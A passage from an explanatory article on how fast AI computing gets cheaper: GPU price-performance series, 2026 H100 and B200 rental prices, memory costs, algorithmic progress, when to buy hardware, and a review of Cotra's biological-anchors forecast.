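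A decade has turned out to be pessimistic, at least for the arithmetic that AI uses, although those newer figures made it look slightly optimistic. The slow trend came from a general benchmark and from the 32-bit speeds of graphics chips, so it missed the tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 for 16-bit arithmetic. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* counted them and found that the price of 16-bit multiply-and-add operations was falling by about 46% a year, or tenfold in roughly four years. Epoch AI later objected that this trend was based on only nine chips.

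### Newer measurements

In 2022 Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years across all the chips, and every 2.1 years among the 26 that researchers had used for well-known machine-learning models. Epoch AI preferred the slower rate, because the faster one might partly reflect researchers buying better chips over time. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, looked only at leading datacentre hardware.

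Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. The chips' 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year and their launch price by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. The newest series, from Epoch AI, weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it each quarter. It shows speed per dollar growing by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%).

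| Series | Hardware | Extra computing per dollar each year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 comment | assumption | 26% | 10 |
| AI Impacts | computers since the 1940s, FLOP/s | 35% | 7.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 graphics chips, 32-bit | 32% | 8.2 |
| Rahman | leading datacentre chips | 30% | 8.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre chips, 32-bit | 31% | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre chips, 16-bit | 41% | 6.7 |
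| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 49% | 5.8 |

### Why the series disagree

Number format matters most. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. Nvidia's chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed of those earlier chips. Their 41% therefore includes a gain from moving to shorter numbers, as well as the gain from tensor cores. Developers got both gains, but they can't keep shortening numbers indefinitely.

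Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold improvement in AI speed between 2016 and 2024, a pattern that people call Huang's law after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the claim compares 19 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with 20,000 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. The later figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when half the numbers are zero. Without the factor of two from sparsity and a factor of four from the shorter numbers, the gain is about 130-fold.

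Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the length of its numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's rating. But the chip in Nvidia's GB300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than twice. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If that rating uses the 4-bit speed, switching to the 8-bit speed would lower it to about 1.5, below the older GB200's 1.76. GB300s made up more than half of spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, so 49% a year is probably too high for 16-bit training.

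That series also covers only three years of uneven improvement, so a different start or end date could change the result a lot. Performance per dollar grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still mostly ordering H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to the next generation.

Prices are another source of disagreement. Large buyers negotiate in private, and Del Sozzo and colleagues couldn't find a launch price for about a third of the chips they studied. Epoch AI's 30% series divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight, whereas its newest series uses the price of the chip alone. The newest series also values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's profit. This is partly why one Google chip appears to offer nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100.

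Inflation accounts for only a few percentage points. Without adjusting for it, the 49% falls to 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust for inflation.

All the recent series use peak speeds, which no training run achieves. The gap between peak and actual speeds could grow, because memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory) per dollar grew by only about 8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about thirty years. A computation limited mainly by memory bandwidth has therefore become cheaper much more slowly than one limited by arithmetic.

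For training in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% a year seems the best single estimate, and anything from 30% to 50% is defensible.

### The 2018 cluster at recent prices

The hardware needed to reach 1 exaFLOP/s now costs about a tenth of what it did in 2018. The commenter needed 500 DGX-2 servers, at a total of $200 million. A buyer today could use the GB200 NVL72, the cabinet of 72 chips described earlier. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cabinet reaches about 180 petaFLOP/s. (Nvidia's specification gives 360, but that assumes sparsity.) Reaching 1 exaFLOP/s takes 5.6 cabinets, which cost $17–22 million at $3–4 million each.

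Chip prices give a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. About 1,010 of them would provide 1 exaFLOP/s for $26 million, and GB200s would provide the same for $15 million. That leaves about $5 million for the rest of the servers, which is plausible.

The commenter expected the cost of computing to fall tenfold by the end of 2028. Nvidia announced the DGX-2 in March 2018 and buyers were receiving GB200s in quantity by early 2025, so the fall took about seven years, which means computing per dollar grew 39% a year. By the commenter's method, the cost of a thousand attempts had fallen to the forecast $40 billion by early 2025, nearly four years early.

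The corrected method gives a lower total. Adding a network and a facility in the same proportions as Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model brings the purchase cost of a cluster to about $35 million. Spreading that over the life of each part and adding running costs gives about $8 million a year, compared with $75 million at 2018 prices. A thousand cluster-years would cost $8 billion.

The new cluster matches the old one in arithmetic but not in memory. The old cluster's 500 servers held 8,000 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 256 terabytes in all. The new cluster's 400 chips have about 77 terabytes. A buyer who needed as much memory as before would spend about $65 million on cabinets, so for that buyer the price has fallen only threefold. This could matter for a brain-like system, since simulating a brain may be limited more by memory than by arithmetic.

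MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* compares the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run in different years. On Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, the run would have cost $12 billion in today's money. On H100s rented in 2026, it costs $105 million. That 114-fold fall over 14 years means that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 40% a year. The comparison is loose because it sets the cost of owning Titan against the cost of renting H100s. It also assumes that an H100 rents for $1.50 an hour. By October 2026 the rate was closer to $2.74, which raises the 2026 cost to about $190 million and lowers the annual growth to 34%.

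### Why rents rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks H100 rental prices through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, as demand for AI agents and for generated images and video grew faster than the supply of chips. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market, but other sources also show rising rents.

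정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports that Ornn, a trading platform for computing, recorded a 22% rise in H100 rental prices in the month to early September. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rates for Nvidia's chips by 17–21% from October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found advertised rates well above the rates in actual transactions, so the price level depends on which rate is used.

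| Date | Kind of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | one-year contract | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| October 2026 | index of transactions | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | median advertised rate | $3.53 |
| October 2026 | Nebius, on demand | $4.50 |

Rents on newer chips have risen too. The B200, a close relative of the GB200's chip, rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn in September. By late November its implied rent was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though the two figures may have been calculated differently. But *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median posted rate for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026.

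Rising rents on existing chips are consistent with the long-run trend in price-performance, which compares one generation of hardware with the next. Rents depend on current supply and demand. When new chips sell out, customers who can't get them bid for old ones, so the rent on a four-year-old H100 can rise even though a newer chip does the same work for less.

In a shortage, the owners of new chips also keep most of the gain in performance per dollar instead of passing it on to renters. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but in September it cost twice as much to rent, so a customer who switched would have saved only about 10% per operation. Someone able to buy GB200s at Epoch AI's 2025 prices got 76% more performance per dollar than from H100s.

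For the 2018 estimate, higher rents raise the cost of one attempt on H100s at 35% utilisation from $50 million at $2 an hour to about $70 million at $2.74. The difference is small for a Fermi estimate, though a company would notice it in its budget.

### The memory shortage

A lasting rise in the cost of memory could slow the hardware trend. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Spending on all components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The 63% figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the underlying estimates all push it in the same direction.

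A larger share for memory doesn't prove a shortage, because newer chips also carry more of it (192 gigabytes in a B200, compared with typically 80 in an H100). Contract prices for the ordinary memory in servers and other computers were a clearer sign. SemiAnalysis expected them to be four to five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made the rental shortage worse. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI expected memory's share to rise further in 2026 if supply tightened.

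The effect on chip prices should be moderate. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data, so components made up roughly a quarter of the price and memory about a sixth, though the datasets don't cover exactly the same chips. If memory doubled in price and chipmakers passed on only the extra cost, a chip would cost about a sixth more. Progress at 40% a year would make up for that in five or six months. But chipmakers may raise prices by more than the extra cost while demand is this strong. Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so the cluster's $20 million price is a 2025 figure, and a buyer in late 2026 might well pay more.

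### Better methods and cheaper answers

Some estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper are much higher. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell about 13-fold a year. According to 华尔街见闻, Deutsche Bank cited Epoch AI's data to report the same rate of decline, with prices nearly halving every quarter for three years.

This is the price of getting an answer from a finished model. If a task costs $100 today and the trend continues, it will cost $7.70 in a year and about 5 cents in three years. Hardware that improves by 40% a year would lower the cost only to $36 in three years, so most of the fall must have other causes. Developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models and to run them more efficiently, and competition may cut their profit margins.

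The rate also varies widely with the task. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Applying a 13-fold annual fall to the 2018 estimate would be a mistake, because the price of a given level of performance starts to fall only after someone has achieved it. The commenter was estimating the cost of the first human-level system, which would be a record training run. The cost of record runs rose about 12-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, even as answers of GPT-4's quality became far cheaper.

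A more relevant quantity is the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Using more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold fall each year. Hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year, so the dollar cost of repeating an existing result falls about fourfold a year. Better methods account for three-quarters of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

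Threefold a year is still a reasonable but very uncertain central estimate. Some estimates from newer models range from 16-fold to about 60-fold a year, but they measure how quickly other developers match an existing ability, which is easier than reaching it first. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from replacing an older network design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Developers who train small models have therefore gained much less than threefold a year.

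It is also unclear how to apply any of these rates to human-level AI. The commenter assumed the computing requirement would stay fixed for ten years. Better methods should lower it, but the measured reductions are relative to systems that have already been trained. Without a human-level system as a baseline, nobody knows how much computing the first one would need, or how many years of threefold reductions would bring it within a given budget.

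## How much does the answer depend on falling prices?

In the last step, the commenter priced all the computing at year-ten prices, then spread the total over ten years. A company that actually spent $4 billion a year would pay more than the year-ten price for almost everything it bought. But it could also use each cluster for several years, which the commenter didn't count.

### A ten-year purchase plan

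Suppose the company spends $4 billion at the start of each year. A cluster costs $400 million in the first year, the price falls steadily by a factor of ten over the decade, and each cluster lasts five years. Only work done by the end of year ten counts.

| Year | Price of a cluster | Clusters bought | Years of use before the deadline | Cluster-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | 10 | 5 | 50 |
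| 2 | $318 million | 13 | 5 | 63 |
| 3 | $252 million | 16 | 5 | 79 |
| 4 | $200 million | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | $159 million | 25 | 5 | 126 |
| 6 | $126 million | 32 | 5 | 158 |
| 7 | $100 million | 40 | 4 | 159 |
| 8 | $80 million | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| 9 | $63 million | 63 | 2 | 126 |
| 10 | $50 million | 79 | 1 | 79 |

If each cluster is used for five years, $4 billion a year buys a total of about 1,090 cluster-years, so $3.7 billion a year would be enough for a thousand. The commenter's figure of $4 billion was about right, but only because two errors cancelled out. The commenter implicitly assumed that each cluster lasts a single year, in which case $4 billion a year would buy only about 350 cluster-years.

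Correcting only the hardware's lifespan gave $800 million a year, but that figure also assumes that every purchase is made at the final price. To get that price, the company would have to wait ten years, buy 200 clusters for $8 billion and run them for another five years.

The same plan works for other rates of price decline:

| Fall in price over ten years | Cluster-years from $4 billion a year | Yearly budget for 1,000 cluster-years |
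|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | $10 billion |
| 10-fold | 1,090 | $3.7 billion |
| 29-fold (40% more computing per dollar each year) | 1,940 | $2.1 billion |
| 100-fold | 4,080 | $1 billion |

Falling prices matter less than the commenter's reasoning implies. Finishing within a year costs $400 billion. Spreading the work over ten years and reusing the clusters cuts that to $100 billion, even if prices never fall. If prices fall tenfold, the cost drops to $37 billion, a further reduction by a factor of only 2.7, because the company buys most of its hardware before prices reach their lowest point.

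A decade with no fall at all would be very unusual. The slowest recent trend AI Impacts reported in 2017 was a tenfold fall every 16 years, which would make the budget $5.6 billion a year. But rental prices can rise in the short term. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that renting a B200 without a long contract cost 28% more in November 2026 than in May. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. The smaller rise on longer contracts may mean the market expects the shortage to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* instead describes a sudden oversupply, so a few months of rental prices are a poor guide to the next ten years.

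### Does the building get cheaper too?

The commenter's $40 billion assumes that the whole cluster becomes ten times cheaper, including the building and its power supply. If only the machines became cheaper, each cluster would cost $20 million for the machines and $200 million for everything else, so a thousand clusters would cost $220 billion. The commenter overestimated the cost of the facility, but with a more realistic $70 million, and a network that gets cheaper along with the machines, the total would still be about $95 billion.

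Datacentres are getting more expensive to build. According to *Data centre construction cost trends*, a survey by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, the cost per watt of an ordinary air-cooled site rose 9% in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. Liquid cooling adds 7–10% to the cost in the United States.

However, the same amount of computing needs fewer watts each year. The cost of a liquid-cooled site depends mostly on how much power it must handle, since mechanical and electrical equipment makes up 81% of the construction cost and the building's shell and architecture 9%. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that a cluster of a given speed would need 29 times less power after a decade. The facility for that cluster would become 17 times cheaper if the cost per watt rose 5.5% a year over that decade, and seven times cheaper if it rose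 15% a year.

The record since 2018 supports this. The commenter's 500 servers needed about 5 MW. The 5.6 modern cabinets that match their speed draw a little over 100 kW each, or 0.6 to 0.7 MW in total. At $14 million a megawatt, the cost of the facility has fallen about eightfold, from $70 million to about $9 million, while the cost of the machines has fallen tenfold. So the commenter was nearly right to apply one rate of decline to everything.

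Having to construct buildings makes it harder to time a purchase of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt datacentre takes about two years to build, so a company that wants the newest chips has to start building before they are on sale. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft shouldn't build everything to one specification, because future chips would have such different power density and cooling needs. He preferred "scaling in time as opposed to scale once". The ten-year plan also spreads purchases over time, with a new batch of chips bought every year.

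### When does it pay to wait?

The company could get more computing for the same money by buying later. In the plan above, $4 billion yields 159 cluster-years if the company spends it in year seven, but only 50 in year one. If the company saved its budget until the start of year seven and then bought every year, it would get about 1,470 cluster-years instead of 1,090. But it would go six years without making any attempts or learning from them.

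The best time to buy has a simple formula if the developer has a fixed budget, buys all its hardware at once, and must finish by a deadline D years away. Let g be the continuous growth rate of computing speed per dollar, and let t be the length of the run. The developer buys at time D − t, so the amount of computing it gets is:

computing ∝ t × e^(g(D − t))

A shorter run lets the developer buy faster hardware but leaves less time to use it. The derivative of total computation with respect to t is e^(g(D − t)) × (1 − gt), which is zero when t = 1/g. If speed per dollar grows 30% a year, g is ln 1.3, or 0.26, and the best run lasts 3.8 years. At 40% a year, it lasts 3.0 years. The best length doesn't depend on the budget, or on the deadline unless it is less than 1/g years away, in which case the developer should start at once.

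If hardware performance per dollar grows 30% a year and the deadline is ten years away, a developer who buys immediately gets ten years of work out of today's hardware. One who waits 6.2 years gets the equivalent of 19.3 years, which is the maximum and nearly twice as much. The exact date isn't critical, because any run of two to six years achieves at least 84% of that maximum. Smaller shifts matter even less. When Cottier and colleagues moved their assumed purchase and training dates by weeks or months, their cost estimates changed by between −4% and +10% on average.

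This calculation leaves out interest. If the unspent budget earns 8.5% a year, waiting becomes more attractive, and the best length for a training run falls from 3.8 years to 2.9.

Astronomers worked out a version without a deadline. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when to buy a computer in order to finish a fixed amount of work as soon as possible. (A footnote says the paper took two days to write.) They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine, then waiting s months before buying gives:

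finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

A job that would take less than 26 months on today's computers finishes soonest if the astronomer starts now. A longer job finishes soonest if the astronomer waits to buy a computer until one can do the job in 26 months. For a job that would take 41.2 months today, that means waiting a year, buying a new computer and finishing 26 months after that, about three months sooner than by starting at once.

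*Simulations* (2012) does the same calculation for physicists and gets a limit of 2.17 years. It adds that they might ignore this limit when a problem is just out of reach, because starting early may let them solve it before a competitor does.

The astronomers' method can be used to work out how long to wait under the 2018 estimate. Suppose a company needs 1,000 cluster-years of work and will only ever buy one $400 million cluster. If prices fall tenfold every decade, it should wait 23.6 years before buying. Its $400 million will then buy 230 times as much computing, and it will finish 4.3 years later, about 28 years from the start. If computing per dollar instead grows 40% a year, as it has in recent years, the company can finish in about 20 years. Waiting can therefore replace nearly all of the spending, provided that prices keep falling for that long and the company doesn't mind when it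 finishes.

*Computational Asteroseismology* describes researchers who built their own cluster and later considered the 26-month limit. They concluded that a builder should also count repair time, because a machine with fewer, slightly faster processors may be worth paying more for if it breaks down less often.

### How long should one training run last?

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to delay a training run besides better hardware. A developer usually fixes its training method at the start of a run, so starting later means using a better method. Developers' budgets have also been growing, so starting later means having more money to spend. Each trend adds its own growth rate to g, which shortens the optimal length of a run.

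The rates used were 0.28 for hardware, 0.54 for algorithms and 1.03 for budgets. The algorithm rate came from image recognition, where the computing needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold in seven years.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| hardware | 3.6 years |
| hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
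| the same three, if the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |

A developer that can add chips partway through a training run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, because it can spend new money as it arrives. Epoch AI's later update therefore left budgets out. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, it put the limit on training time at 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times have been growing, and on current trends they will reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could then slow unless developers use more chips.

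The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold a year as a possibility, and at that rate the limit would be under five months.

The commenter's one-year attempts are slightly too long by this standard. The effect on the ten-year plan is more serious. If methods improve threefold a year, a cluster-year in year ten is worth almost 20,000 in year one, and nearly three-quarters of the plan's useful computing happens in the final year. The earlier spending is still useful because methods improve through experiments. A single developer can wait for others to find better methods, but if every developer waited, nobody would find them.

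### Do developers actually wait?

There is little sign that developers plan their training runs around falling prices. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory on 95 training runs. On average, developers used chips that had been out for 2.5 years, which gave them about half as much computing per dollar as the best available hardware. Among runs of more than 10^20 FLOP, the average chip age was three years. The longest run lasted six months, which is within most of the theory's limits but also consistent with many other theories.

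New chips come out every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't provide access to better hardware. Even the gain from waiting a year varies widely. In Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025.

The theory also counts the whole purchase price as a cost of one run, although the owner can keep using the chips afterwards. Because rents normally fall over time, a developer that rents should wait until just before the deadline and then rent a huge number of chips, rather than train for years. In practice, that number is limited because chips become less efficient when too many share a job, and suppliers have limited stock.

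Epoch AI replied that the argument still gives a good upper limit, even if developers don't think this way. It thought developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. That seems right, and it applies to the commenter's company too. A company that waited six years to save a quarter of its computing costs could easily lose the market to one that didn't wait.

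### Which inputs matter most?

Each input to the 2018 estimate has a plausible range. Dividing the cost at the expensive end by the cost at the cheap end shows how much that input matters. The last column gives this ratio in orders of magnitude.

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on the yearly budget | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a brain | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000-fold | 4.0 |
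| Number of attempts, or R&D multiplier | 4 to 1,000 | 250-fold | 2.4 |
| Length of training at human speed | 1 to 18 years | 18-fold | 1.3 |
| Fall in price over ten years | none to 100-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| Utilisation | 15% to 35% | 2.3-fold | 0.4 |
| Hardware life | 3 to 7 years | 1.5-fold | 0.2 |
| Facility overhead | 35% to 100% | 1.5-fold | 0.2 |

The ranges for price and the brain are debatable. If price-performance keeps growing by 30% to 50% a year, the budget varies only 2.2-fold, and the price trend matters about as much as utilisation. The 10,000-fold range for the brain is narrow compared with the published estimates that AI Impacts collected, which differ by a factor of 10^16. Hardware life matters less here than for a datacentre's yearly cost, because the deadline arrives long before clusters bought near the end of the plan wear out.

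The choice of machine can matter more than several years of progress. Carlsmith's 2020 report, published by Coefficient Giving, prices a V100 that performs 10^14 FLOP/s at about $10,000, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at about $1 billion. Fugaku therefore cost 25 times as much per FLOP/s. Its price covers a complete system and its development, and scientists need more precise arithmetic than AI does, but an estimate of the cost of matching the brain's computation would have been far too pessimistic if it had used the price of the best-known supercomputer.

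Because hardware gets cheaper over time, disagreement about how much computing the brain does leads to disagreement about when human-level AI will be affordable. In 2015 Grace put the cost of running the three brain simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap at $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, it would take 12, 28 and 40 years for the hardware to cost no more than a person earning $100 an hour. If computing per dollar instead grows 40% a year, a tenfold fall takes nearly seven years, and the waits become about 20, 48 and 68 years. On the same trend, Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing, which spans four orders of magnitude, corresponds to 27 years of progress. No realistic change in the price trend would offset an error that large in the brain estimate.

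If the errors are independent, the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squares of the last column, which is about 5.0 orders of magnitude. Knowing utilisation, hardware life and overhead exactly would reduce it by less than 0.1. Knowing the brain's speed exactly would reduce it to 2.9, which still leaves an 800-fold range. These figures are approximate, partly because the errors may not be independent. For example, a method that needs little computing per attempt might be hard to find and so take a great many attempts, in which case errors in the two largest inputs would partly offset each other.

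### What a single answer hides

A Fermi estimate usually multiplies one middle value for each input, so it doesn't show this spread. Suppose a cluster costs either $40 million or $4 billion, and a developer needs either 10 attempts or 1,000. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are $400 million and 100 attempts, so a standard estimate would be $40 billion. If the four combinations are equally likely, one costs $400 million, which a well-funded startup could pay, two cost $40 billion, and one costs $4 trillion, which nobody could pay. The average is just over $1 trillion, which is about 25 times the standard estimate and isn't close to any of the possible totals.

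Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how badly this can mislead. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it should contain other civilisations, yet we see none. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several uncertain factors. In a simplified example, the researchers multiplied nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its middle value of 0.1 gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at any star, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10^−44. When the researchers instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

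The average number of civilisations is 100 either way, but a few draws with very large numbers pull the average up, and half of all draws give fewer than nine. Costs behave in the same way, so it is more useful for a company to know how likely the total is to fall within its budget. That probability can't be worked out from a single figure, however carefully someone has estimated each factor.

With every input set to the middle of its range in the table, the ten-year plan's budget is only $3–4 million a year. OpenAI spent more than a thousand times that on R&D compute in 2024 alone without producing human-level AI. So either the true requirement is well above the middle of these ranges, or developers have had enough computing power for some time and lack a method that uses it as well as a brain does. Falling prices would help in the first case, but in the second they would only make the search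 for that method cheaper.

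## What have fuller cost models concluded, and how have they held up?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020) gave probabilities to a wide range of training run sizes, from a little more computation than one brain does in a lifetime to all the computation nervous systems have done since they first evolved. Cotra then worked out when developers could afford each size. She wrote the 200-plus-page draft for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

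Cotra wrote about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she gave a more precise test: it would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it does now. The commenter's talking robot of 2018 might not meet that test.

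### Cotra's anchors

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough to produce general intelligence. But there are several ways to count the computing that "trained" a brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the six that Cotra used and the weight she gave to each. The figures are for training with the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
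|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-speed network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a brain-speed network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-speed network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-speed network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
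| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

The three horizon anchors have most of the weight. For each of them, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The first number is roughly the speed of a brain. The second is the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for a skill whose results take months to show. Cotra considered it the most uncertain number in the report. The third follows from scaling laws, because a network that runs at the speed of a brain would have a certain number of parameters, and networks with more parameters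 need more data.

The other anchors also involve large adjustments. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain uses only about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra's lifetime figure is 10,000 times higher, partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower figure would have implied that programs like AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft, already had a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

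### From anchors to a date

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold gain. She expected better methods to halve the computing requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

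These assumptions give the largest affordable run for any year. By 2050, the computing a dollar buys would have doubled 12 times, to 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending would have reached its limit of $233 billion, based on the size of the American economy in 2021. That would buy about 10^32 FLOP. If methods also improve 4,000-fold, the run would achieve as much as one of about 4 × 10^35 FLOP using 2020 methods.

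That is more than the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 60% of the weight. Cotra's own figure for 2050 was lower, at 47%, because each anchor covers a wide range around its median and because limits on how much methods can improve start to matter. The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

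Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brought her forecast forward, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. One of several reasons was that AI might be transformative without being able to do nearly every job a remote worker can do. If it could automate most AI research, the rest might follow quickly, and writing code gives fast feedback, which favours the short-horizon anchor. Cotra also concluded that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. She guessed that there was about a 15% chance of training transformative AI for less than $10 billion.

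### Why the date now looks too late

Cotra's forecast of raw computing was remarkably good. A $1 billion run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar comes to 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5 × 10^26. It cost somewhat less than she expected, at $500–800 million, and each dollar bought more, at 6 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP. (Her 2022 correction would have put the 2025 figure at nearly 4 × 10^18, so on this evidence the original estimate was the better one.)

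Cotra's forecast of how fast methods would improve was much too low. Her main evidence was the 44-fold gain in image recognition, which amounts to halving the computing required every 16 months. She assumed a halving would take two to three years instead, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad goal that nobody has reached. At her rate, methods would have improved about fourfold between 2020 and 2025. The central estimate for language models is a threefold improvement a year, or about 240-fold over the same period. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

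In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blames this input for most of the error. He cites Epoch AI figures showing that effective compute, which is raw computing multiplied by the gain from better methods, grows 10.7-fold a year. That combines 3.6-fold growth in computing with 3-fold growth in efficiency. Alexander says Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth in total, but her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5. *Takeoff Speeds Update* gives the same rate for a later model by Tom Davidson that built on hers.

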